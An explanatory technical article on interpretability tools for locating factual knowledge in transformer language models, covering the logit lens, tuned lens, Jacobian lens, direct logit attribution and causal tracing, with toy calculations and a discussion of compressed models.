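# The logit lens and causal tracing for locating facts in language models, and their reliability on compressed models

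## How a language model answers a factual question

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives every word or word fragment in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until its predictions fit a large body of text. The model learns many facts about the world in this way, without anyone entering them by hand. Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", a trained model will usually rank "Paris" at or near the top, but none of its weights are labeled as relating to the Eiffel Tower.

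The logit lens and causal tracing are methods for finding where in the model such an answer arises. The logit lens converts the model's intermediate states into words, layer by layer. Causal tracing corrupts the prompt, then restores single intermediate states to find which ones recover the answer. Researchers developed both methods on full-precision models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). Many models that people now download are compressed copies, and a method that works on the original may not work on the copy.

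### From the prompt to a probability

Nearly all language models today are transformers, neural networks built from a stack of similar layers. A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It may split "Eiffel" into two or three tokens and leave "Tower" whole. "Tower" is then the last subject token, the final token of the entity the fact is about. An embedding matrix gives each token a starting vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) puts the length of these vectors at hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

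The layers then update the vector at every position. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, has 48 layers, each containing an attention sub-layer and an MLP (a small feed-forward network). The attention sub-layer consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. At "of", each head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted sum of the information it extracts from those positions to the vector at "of". The MLP expands the vector at each position, typically to four times its length, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. Because the MLP handles each position separately, "Tower" can influence the vector at "of" only through attention.

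Attention heads cannot use information from later positions, so the vectors at "Tower" are the same whether the rest of the sentence is about the city, the height or the architect. Whatever the model retrieves at that position therefore cannot depend on which of these facts is needed.

For a single position the update in layer l is

h_l = h_(l-1) + a_l + m_l

where h_l is the hidden state after the layer, a_l the output of attention and m_l the output of the MLP. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the work that introduced causal tracing for facts, write the model in this form. In GPT-2 the MLP runs after attention and takes its output into account; some other models compute the two side by side. The plus signs are the important part. Neither sub-layer replaces the vector it receives, so the hidden state at any depth is the original embedding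 plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

A later layer can cancel what an earlier layer added to the stream, although *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the additive structure as preserving information across depth. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads add the negative of an earlier layer's contribution, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, cite later evidence of heads doing this in a small transformer. They also note that the length of the vector grows roughly exponentially with depth in several models, so a contribution of fixed size makes up a smaller share of the vector the later it is added.

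After the last layer, L, the model uses only the hidden state at the final position, "of", to predict the next token:

p = softmax(W_U · LN(h_L))

LN is the final normalization. In GPT-2 it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift; Llama 2 and many newer models skip the subtraction. The unembedding matrix W_U produces one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1.

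Since h_L is a sum and multiplication by W_U is linear, one can multiply each term by W_U separately. The logit of "Paris" is then the sum of contributions from the embedding, every head and every MLP. Normalization complicates this slightly because its divisor depends on the whole vector, so analysts hold the divisor fixed. *Formulation*, a set of course notes (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024), concludes that one can inspect the stream in terms of vocabulary at any point, which is the idea behind the logit lens. The split covers only direct contributions. An MLP that adds nothing directly to the "Paris" logit may still supply a vector that a later head turns into "Paris".

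### MLPs as key-value memories

MLPs hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, which makes them an obvious place to look for facts. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2020) proposed treating each MLP as a memory of key-value pairs. Without its bias terms, an MLP computes f(x·Kᵀ)·V, where x is the input vector, K and V are weight matrices and f is a nonlinear function. Each row of K is a key, and the better x matches it, the larger the resulting coefficient. The corresponding row of V is a value, a vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream in proportion to that coefficient. On this view, a model might contain a key that responds to "Tower" when it follows "Eiffel", paired with a value that pushes the residual stream toward Paris or France.

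This is a hypothesis, and the support for it is uneven. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and had graduate students examine the 25 training passages that activated each key most. The students found at least one recognizable pattern for every key. Geva and colleagues also multiplied each value by the output embedding matrix and checked whether its top token matched the word that followed the passage that activated the key most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 the agreement rose to 3.5%. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the link between keys and values is real. Still, an MLP is clearly not a lookup table with one fact per row. A typical input activated hundreds of memories per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every memory in it.

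Meng and colleagues adapt the idea by treating a whole weight matrix as one associative memory, without assigning a pattern to each neuron. Under their hypothesis, MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject at "Tower" in the Eiffel Tower prompt, and attention in higher layers copies the result to "of". *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes knowledge retrieval as "one interpretation" of what MLPs do.

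### Probability, rank and logit difference

Both tools require a measure of how strongly the model favors the right answer, and researchers mainly use three. Probability is the softmax output for "Paris". Rank is the position of "Paris" among all tokens sorted by score, with 1 at the top. Logit difference is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "Rome" as the wrong answer because their second prompt replaces the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum.

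Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, with logits of 4 for "the", 2 for "London" and −1 for "Rome". The logit of "Paris" starts at 1 and rises in steps of 2.

| Logit of "Paris" | Logit difference ("Paris" − "Rome") | Probability of "Paris" | Rank of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.2% | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 24.4% | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 70.4% | 1 |
| 7 | 8 | 94.6% | 1 |
| 9 | 10 | 99.2% | 1 |

Every step is the same size in logits, but a step changes the probability by 46 percentage points in the middle of the range and by less than 5 at the end. The rank stops changing once "Paris" reaches the top. Raising e to the logit difference gives the ratio of the two probabilities. In a task where the model must choose between two names, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports an average logit difference of about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the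 wrong one.

The apparent location of a fact can depend on the choice of measure. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, plot several measures for one experiment on GPT-2 medium with the Eiffel Tower prompt. The rank jumps around layer 15, as the answer moves into second and then first place. The probability jumps around layer 17 and flattens out after layer 18, while the logit difference rises only modestly around layer 17.

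Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures and trusting logit difference most when the measures disagree. Logit difference follows the additive arithmetic of the residual stream, and it cancels out anything that raises "Paris" and "Rome" equally, such as a component that promotes city names in general. However, the difference also grows when the logit for the wrong answer falls. If a corrupted prompt has made the model favor "Rome", further damage that flattens the output will lower "Rome" and look like a partial recovery of "Paris". Checking the two logits separately guards against this mistake, which seems especially worthwhile with a compressed model, where some damage is present from the start.

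### What "where is the fact?" can mean

Asking where a model stores a fact can mean asking at least three different questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

The logit lens is a way to find the layers and positions at which "Paris" can be decoded from the hidden state. It passes intermediate states through the model's own output head, whereas older methods trained a separate probe for each layer, as Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) explain in *Lenses*. Failure to find "Paris" this way is weak evidence that the hidden state lacks it. *interpreting GPT*, the blog post that introduced the method, cautions that hidden states probably contain other information that does not show up as scores over tokens.

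Causal tracing instead intervenes on the states to find which ones are causally used, meaning that changing them changes the answer. Its results can differ from those of the lens in either direction. A state at "Tower" might encode little more than "this is the Eiffel Tower", in which case restoring it could bring "Paris" back even though the lens finds no "Paris" there. "Paris" might also be readable in a state that no later component uses. At the very end of the computation the two methods must agree, since the last hidden state at "of" fully determines the output. Meng and colleagues therefore call strong effects near the end of the prompt unsurprising, and regard the ones at the last subject token as their discovery.

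A fact that the model retains between prompts must be stored in its weights, because hidden states exist only while the model processes a prompt. Neither the logit lens nor causal tracing examines the weights directly. Meng and colleagues test storage in a separate experiment, in which they rewrite the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer. Researchers disagree about how much a successful rewrite proves about where the fact was originally stored. A claim such as "the fact is in layer 17" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the fact is readable, used or stored there.

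### Why people run these tools on compressed models

Three common ways to modify a model are quantization, pruning and fine-tuning. Quantization stores the weights, and sometimes the activations, in fewer bits by rounding them to a coarser set of values. Pruning removes weights, neurons, attention heads or entire layers. Fine-tuning continues training on new data, which changes the weights without shrinking the model. Developers often combine it with the other two.

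People increasingly use quantized models, which is one reason to study them. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analyzed downloads from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models. In their sample of the most popular models, quantized ones accounted for 1.1% of downloads in 2023, 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025. Three groups that specialize in repackaging other developers' models, partly by quantizing them, accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. Downloads are only a proxy for use, and the counts include image and speech models as well as language models, but the quantized share is clearly rising. Anyone auditing a deployed system therefore needs to examine the copy that is running, which may be quantized.

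Researchers also analyze compressed models because of hardware limits. Inseq's *Locating Factual Knowledge in GPT-2*, a worked example for a software library, analyzes GPT-2 XL on a graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory. At 32 bits per weight, the model's 1.5 billion parameters would fill the card before any computation began, so the example loads the model in 8 bits, which takes a quarter of the space. For a model with 70 billion parameters, going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the weights from 140 gigabytes to 35. The Inseq example uses gradients, rather than the logit lens or causal tracing, to estimate how much each layer contributes to a true answer over a false one, such as "Madrid" over "Paris" as the capital of Spain. With all three methods, it is tempting to compress a model so that the analysis fits on the available hardware, then present the result as a finding about the original model.

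An auditor of a deployed compressed model needs the tools to work on that copy, even if they would give different results on the original model. A researcher who quantized a model to fit it on a GPU with limited memory also needs the findings to hold for the full-precision model.

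## Reading a prediction at each layer with the logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's unembedding matrix to the hidden state after every layer instead of only after the last. This is possible because all the hidden states have the same length. The resulting scores show what the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers.

### The procedure

For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the steps are:

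1. Run the model once and save (or "cache") the hidden state at "of" after each layer.
2. Apply the model's final normalization to each saved state.
3. Multiply each normalized state by the unembedding matrix to get one logit per token.
4. Apply the softmax to turn the logits into probabilities.
5. Plot the probability and the rank of "Paris" against the layer number.

The reading after layer l is

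p_l = softmax(W_U · LN(h_l))

This is the model's own output formula with h_l in place of the final state h_L. At the last layer, the reading must therefore match the model's real output, so comparing the two is a convenient way to test the code. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) uses the lens to check whether a state is already aligned with the model's learned output space.

Suppose that a hidden state has only two entries, (2, 1), and the vocabulary has three tokens. The unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "Rome" and (−1, −1) for "the". Ignoring normalization, the logits are:

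- "Paris": 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2
- "Rome": 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1
- "the": 2 × (−1) + 1 × (−1) = −3

Raising e to these powers gives about 7.39, 2.72 and 0.05. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005.

Shrinking the state to (0.2, 0.1) preserves its direction and the ranking, but the probabilities become 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24. A vector's length alone can therefore change how confident a prediction looks. Hidden states tend to grow with depth, so without normalization the curve for "Paris" could climb just because the vectors got longer. Normalization removes this effect by bringing every state to a standard size. Its learned scale also weights some entries more than others, so skipping normalization can change the ranking too.

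Implementations differ slightly in how they normalize the states. The blog post that introduced the lens left out the learned scale and shift, while *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applies the full final normalization. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) first checks whether a vector has already been through a normalization layer, to avoid normalizing it twice. It is also easy to track the wrong token. GPT-2 has separate tokens for "Paris" with and without a leading space, and the one with the space is the likely continuation here.

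### What the 2020 post found in GPT-2

The pseudonymous author nostalgebraist published the method in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*. A commenter pointed out that a paper on BERT, another language model, had described essentially the same technique a few months earlier. Nostalgebraist mainly used the 48-layer GPT-2, which has hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The input text was part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract.

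The readings usually began as nonsense or as shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then improved. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top prediction was "oreceptor" in the intermediate layers and later became the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it was "million" in the intermediate layers and a comma in the final layers, although the text continued with "billion". The model's final prediction was often among the top candidates by the middle layers, even when it was not yet ranked first.

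The input token disappeared from the readings much faster than nostalgebraist expected. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so decoding the embedding of "Tower" gives back "Tower". After one layer, the distribution already looked more like the final prediction than like the input. Nostalgebraist measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

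An addendum softened this finding. KL divergence depends on which distribution one starts from, and when nostalgebraist measured from the input instead of the output, the jump after the first layer was still there but much smaller. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,257. Rare words seemed to last longer. In a passage that used "plasma" twice, the token stayed unusually prominent at its first occurrence, and the model predicted the repeat only in its very last layers. However, "G" and "PT" faded quickly in the other passage, which did not fit nostalgebraist's guess that the model preserves rare tokens for copying.

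Nostalgebraist was also unsure why the lens works. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing information, and the unembedding would then produce gibberish. This is less likely because each layer adds to the existing vector, and because training usually penalizes large weights, which favors many small changes over a few big ones. That explains why the later layers change smoothly, but not why the input is lost so abruptly. A commenter suggested that the embedding amounts to a prediction from a single word, and that the first layer improves it greatly by bringing in the context.

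In models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, even the starting vector may not decode to its own token. Elhage and colleagues show that a model with no layers would do best by using the two matrices to predict which word usually follows, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The fact that an input token is missing from the readings is therefore poor evidence that the model has discarded it.

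Gupta and colleagues later measured the early guesses on Wikipedia text, using a lens with a learned correction for each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, a 32-layer open model, the ten most common tokens made up over 75% of top guesses after the first layer but only about a third of final predictions. Almost 80% of those early guesses changed by the final layer.

### Choosing what to decode

The model's answer comes from the last position, "of", so that is the natural place to read the prediction. The model also predicts a next token at every other position. At "Tower", for example, it predicts what follows "The Eiffel Tower", which is more likely to be "is" than "Paris".

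Even so, readings at the last subject token can show what the model has retrieved about the subject. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) decoded states at this token in GPT-2. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 included "Marvel", "comics", "armor" and "Stark". In the middle and upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it, after common words were removed. These readings suggest that the model has retrieved many associations with the subject but has not yet selected an answer from them.

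The logit lens can also decode part of the stream. Datta and colleagues read the stream twice per layer, before attention and before the MLP, to trace a change to one sub-layer. Geva and colleagues decoded each sub-layer's output separately at the last position. For 68.2% of queries, the top token of at least one attention output matched the model's final answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. A whole hidden state contains everything added so far, so "Paris" can stay at the top through many layers that contribute nothing to that prediction.

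The simplest way to handle answers that span several tokens is to exclude them. Geva and colleagues instead count the first token as the answer, for example "Wash" for "Washington". This works when the first token identifies the answer, but "New" could begin "New York", "New Delhi" or "New Orleans". To read later tokens, one adds the correct earlier tokens to the prompt and runs the model again.

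Each token of a multi-token answer should have its own curve. With three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, Gupta and colleagues found that the first token emerged around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Later tokens can be easier to predict, as "City" is once "New York" is in the prompt. If all tokens are averaged together, a dataset with many long answers can therefore make recall appear to happen in earlier layers, even if the model handles the facts in the same way.

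### Direct logit attribution

The lens shows when an answer becomes visible. Direct logit attribution measures how much each component adds to the answer's final logit. For a component with output c at the last position, its contribution to "Paris" is

DLA(c) = w_Paris · LN*(c)

Here w_Paris is the row of the unembedding matrix for "Paris". LN* is the final normalization without its constant shift and with its divisor fixed at the value for the complete final state. The logit of "Paris" is the sum of these contributions over all components, plus a constant for the shift and any biases.

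The toy state (2, 1) could be the sum of three outputs, again ignoring normalization:

| Component | Vector added | "Paris" logit | "Rome" logit | "the" logit | Lens probability of "Paris" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.24 |
| MLP | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.26 |
| Later attention head | (1.5, −0.5) | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.73 |
| Total | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | −3 | 0.73 |

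The MLP raises the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" equally, so the difference between them comes from the attention head, which raises "Paris" and lowers "Rome". This is why researchers often attribute the logit difference instead of a single logit. For example, *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) applies the method to prompts that contradict a memorized capital city, comparing how strongly each head promotes the capital in the prompt over the memorized one.

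In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) used direct logit attribution to study prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" in Pythia-2.8B. Because a head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, they could also separate the subject's contribution from that of the rest of the prompt. Some heads drew mainly on the subject and promoted its attributes regardless of the question. One such head promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt was about his country. Other heads responded to "country of" by promoting many countries, regardless of the subject, and MLPs at the last position did much the same. Still others combined both kinds of information. Most of these contributions were too weak or too unspecific to produce the answer alone, but together they favored the right one.

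The results from Pythia-2.8B are a good reason not to assume that a single layer supplies most of the boost to the correct token, although the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says this simpler pattern is often what happens. Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten dataset, but they found similar mechanisms in several other models.

A large contribution can also be misleading, because a later component may cancel it. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a head in the first layer of a four-layer model. Heads two layers later removed about 90% of its output from the residual stream. In direct logit attribution, the early head still appeared to promote "bottom" after "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". Its score barely changed when the researchers fed it input from unrelated text, so the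 score did not reflect anything in the prompt. They recommend testing prompts with different answers and checking the results with activation patching. They studied only one head in one small model, but the same error is arithmetically possible in any transformer.

### Reading the curve for a fact

On a typical plot for a one-token fact, the probability of the answer, such as "Paris", stays near zero through the early layers, though its rank may already be improving from the thousands to the hundreds or tens. The probability then climbs steeply over a few layers and levels off. Using their corrected lens, Gupta and colleagues found that one-token answers emerged around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B, both 32-layer models. Words like "the" ranked first by around layer 5 when they were the correct next token.

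A plot should show both a token's rank and its probability. *LLM Microscope* (2025) points out that a token with probability 0.01 may be the top candidate in an ambiguous context but far down the list in a clear one. Plotting "Rome" alongside "Paris" also helps, because the layer where the two curves separate is more informative about this particular fact than a rise they share.

Some curves turn down near the end. Datta and colleagues asked models to count letters in words, a task on which Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answers "1". On prompts the model got wrong, the lens showed the wrong answer's lead over the right one growing in the last layers. The final layer alone raised the probability of the habitual answer by about 30%. Yet classifiers trained on the hidden states could usually recover the correct count from the word's last token. Letter counting is not factual recall, but the result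 is a reason to inspect the whole curve when a model gives a wrong answer.

### Why a late rise does not mean late storage

A steep rise at layer 30 shows that "Paris" became readable at "of" around that depth, but the information may have come from somewhere else. In GPT-2, Geva and colleagues removed the MLP outputs from ten consecutive early layers at the last subject token. This cut the share of subject-related words in the layer-40 readings by about 88%, whereas removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. In a separate test, they blocked attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%.

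These results broadly fit the hypothesis of Meng and colleagues that information builds up at "Tower" and moves to "of" much later, but they extend the role of the MLPs to early layers. The lens curve at "of" shows when the information arrives. Attention does more than copy a finished answer, because when an attention output had the answer as its top token, the answer's average rank at the subject position was only about 1,000.

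Some facts may be stored in late layers. In 30.2% of these cases, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose own weights linked the subject to the answer, and most of these heads were in layers 24 to 45. A late rise is compatible with early storage, late storage or both.

The measuring method can also make the rise appear at a later layer. Probability can jump suddenly even when the logit grows steadily, and the lens may fail to decode an answer that is already present. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), a learned correction made the relevant computation visible six layers earlier.

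### Readable answers that the model does not use

The state at "Tower" after the last layer can contain information that is readable but unused. Geva and colleagues found that subject-related words kept becoming more common in the readings at this position through the last layer. But information can move from "Tower" to "of" only through attention in a later layer. Since no layer follows the last one, the final state at "Tower" cannot affect the answer at "of", even if its top token is "Paris".

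*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) found the same mismatch in how a language model represents the expertise of the person it is talking to. A trained classifier read this attribute best at layer 8, but changing the state there had no effect on the output. Changes began to affect the output only near layer 36. The study covers one model and 28 base conversations, so the layer numbers may not apply elsewhere.

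A state can also influence the model's answer when that answer is hard to read from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in vision models that count objects, some middle-layer states influenced the answer although classifiers could barely read the count from them. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the Eiffel Tower. At layer 20, the lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" only third at the word "Tower". Copying that state into a prompt about the Colosseum changed the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

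## When the logit lens misreads a layer, and corrected lenses

The logit lens works well only if a middle layer represents "Paris" along roughly the same direction as the last layer, and nothing in a transformer guarantees this. In the toy example, the state (2, 1) gave "Paris" a probability of 0.73. Rotating that state by 90 degrees turns it into (−1, 2). The unembedding rows are still (1, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "Rome" and (−1, −1) for "the", so the logits become −1, 2 and −1. The lens now gives "Rome" a probability of 0.91 and "Paris" 0.05.

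The rotated state contains as much information as the original, since rotating it back recovers (2, 1). If the model's later layers rotate it back, the model answers "Paris". Someone reading the lens curve would wrongly conclude that the model favored "Rome" until late in the computation.

A quarter turn is unlikely in a real model, but smaller mismatches are common, and in some models they make the lens useless for most layers.

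### Failures on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

The final hidden state is the state after layer l plus everything the later layers add:

h_L = h_l + F_(l+1) + … + F_L

The logit lens sets all the F terms to zero. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice. If the later layers add a vector that is far from zero on average, the unembedding may depend on that vector, and a state without it can decode to nonsense.

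In GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, the lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21. This was true even with a modified lens that nostalgebraist had proposed for this model family, which runs the state through the model's last layer before decoding it. With BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, the lens would then output "of" at the position of "of".

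Belrose and colleagues also measured the lens's bias, meaning its tendency to favor certain tokens regardless of the text. They averaged the lens's probabilities and the model's output probabilities over all positions in a large text sample, then computed the KL divergence between the two averages. A lens that only lacked information would be less certain at each position, but it would still give "Paris" about the same average probability as the model does. The bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The same measure gives 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model 75 times as large. A rise in the lens's probability for "Paris" across layers may therefore reflect a bias against the token that fades with depth.

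A third measurement compared the hidden state's covariance matrix, which summarizes how its entries vary together, across layers. In Pythia 12B, two outlier entries that appear at layer 4 dominate this matrix. With those two removed, the matrices of two layers became steadily less similar as the distance between the layers grew, which Belrose and colleagues call representational drift. The matrix often changed sharply at the final layer, whose format the logit lens assumes.

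### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for both problems by applying a learned affine map before the unembedding:

q_l = softmax(W_U · LN(A_l h_l + b_l))

A_l is a square matrix that converts the layer's format into the final layer's. In the toy example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) turns (−1, 2) back into (2, 1). The vector b_l represents the average of what the later layers add. Each layer has its own A_l and b_l, and the model's weights stay frozen.

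Training adjusts the map to minimize the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution p and the lens's distribution q_l:

minimize E[ KL(p ‖ q_l) ]

The lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the true next word, so adding facts that the model lacks does not improve the lens's score. Belrose and colleagues trained on held-out text from each model's pretraining data where they could get it. For GPT-2 and BLOOM, they used the validation set of the Pile, a large public text collection. Every map started as the identity, so the lens began as a logit lens. Training took 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens, and finished in under an hour on a server with eight graphics cards.

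The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens, with lower perplexity at every layer of every Pythia model and of GPT-NeoX-20B, and it was much less biased. It also helped in some practical uses. Belrose and colleagues tried to detect prompts containing a malicious instruction by tracking how the readings changed across the layers of Pythia 12B. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one detector scored 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.61 with the logit lens, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, a method that used hidden states from a single middle layer, without decoding them into words, did about as well overall.

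Drift seems to be a large part of what the maps correct. A map trained on one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a small loss, and the loss was smaller when the two layers' covariance matrices were more similar (rank correlation of −0.78).

The size of A_l, which grows with the square of the state's length, used to limit the method to models of at most 20 billion parameters. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) restrict each matrix to the identity plus a low-rank correction, which needs far fewer numbers. This let them train 482 lenses for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, covering attention and MLP activations as well as the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, the earliest layers remained the hardest to decode, even with full-size matrices.

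### Does the tuned lens use what the model uses?

A trained decoder can rely on patterns that the model itself doesn't use. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the hidden state whose removal most changed the tuned lens's output. They then removed the same directions from the model's hidden state and ran the remaining layers to see how the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model.

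They also checked whether the lens's output changed in the same way as the model's. For Pythia 160M, they took the ten most influential directions at each layer and replaced the state's values along them with values from unrelated text. The changes in the two outputs were more alike at later layers, and somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

These results make it unlikely that the lens relies on features the model doesn't use. But the lens and the model could depend on the same feature, with the lens converting it into an answer several layers before the model does.

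For example, suppose one entry of the hidden state is always 0 or 2, and a later layer adds 3 whenever the entry exceeds 1, so the final value is 0 or 5. The best linear fit multiplies the entry by 2.5, which turns 2 into 5 before the later layer has added anything. Training rewards the tuned lens for the same kind of shortcut. Li and Janson (2024) object in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that a lens might base its output on directions that predict which information later layers will add.

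*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) reports evidence of this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt whose answer was "red" and whose unstated intermediate step was "Mars", the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onward. "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks in some layers. In roughly the first third of the model, removing b_l made the tuned lens's readings almost identical to the logit lens's. The tuned lens's advantage there came from b_l, which is the same for every prompt and so carries no information about any particular fact.

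For the Eiffel Tower prompt, the state at "of" might contain only "Eiffel Tower" and "a city comes next". A trained matrix could combine these into "Paris" before the model does, making the answer appear too early. Gupta and colleagues used this kind of lens to find the layer where one-token answers emerge, so the layers they report may be too early.

### Cutting off later attention

Li and Janson propose a different correction, the optimal constant attention lens. To read the state at "of" after layer l, it keeps all the model's later MLPs but replaces the output of each later attention sub-layer at that position with a constant vector. The constants are trained to keep the result as close as possible to the model's normal output. They are the same for every prompt, so no information about the Eiffel Tower can reach "of" from earlier positions after layer l.

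In GPT-2 XL, this lens needs at most about 75,000 trained parameters per reading, compared with 2.56 million for a tuned lens. It also matches the model much more closely. Its loss fell below 0.01 around layer 35, a level the tuned lens did not reach even at the last layer.

Li and Janson then altered hidden states in several ways and compared the effects on each lens with the effects on the model. At every layer, the effects on their lens matched those on the model more closely, in both size and direction, than the effects on the tuned lens did. This is perhaps unsurprising, since their lens runs the state through the model's own MLPs.

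The low loss at layer 35 suggests that, on average, the last position has by then received almost all the information needed for the prediction. It does not show that "Paris" is already readable there, because a later MLP might still turn the information into the answer. The optimal constant attention lens is therefore better at showing when information arrives than when it becomes readable as a word. Li and Janson also use trained constants to corrupt the subject in causal tracing.

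### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find concepts that a model is in a position to put into words. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here, each entry gives the change in one number of the final hidden state per unit of change in one number of an earlier state. For each layer l, the lens uses the average Jacobian

J_l = E[ ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(l,t) ], with t′ ≥ t

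The average covers many prompts, all positions t in each prompt, and both the current position and all later ones (t′). The reading is

softmax(W_U · LN(J_l h_l))

If J_l is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. If the later layers rotate the toy state (−1, 2) back to (2, 1), J_l is that rotation, and the lens correctly favors "Paris". In the example with the added 3, the derivative is 1 at both 0 and 2, so the J-lens leaves 2 unchanged. It misses the added 3 because the derivative only measures the effect of tiny changes, and these don't cross the threshold that adds the 3.

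Gurnee and colleagues computed the average from 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each, though ten sequences were enough to beat the other two lenses in their tests on Sonnet 4.5. After this one-time step, each reading takes only one matrix multiplication (*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, 2026). The *Jacobian Lens* collection on Hugging Face has ready-made lenses for several open models.

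Including later positions matters when reading facts. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves "basketball" at "Jordan", where it is an unlikely next token but may well come up later. According to the review, versions of the J-lens that consider only the current position do only slightly better than the logit lens in the paper's tests. The same reasoning suggests the J-lens is a good choice for reading the last subject token, such as "Tower".

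Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt had a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these concepts best on all six sets, and the tuned lens did worst. On the prompt that leads to "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but only in the upper layers. When they removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept in multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the others. However, the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token.

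The J-lens can show only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and in Sonnet 4.5 its readings were mostly noise in the first third of the layers. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. The paper shows that averaging favors directions whose effects are large, steady across token positions and similar across contexts. A direction that the model uses only for one narrow kind of question may therefore disappear from the average, even if it is essential for that question.

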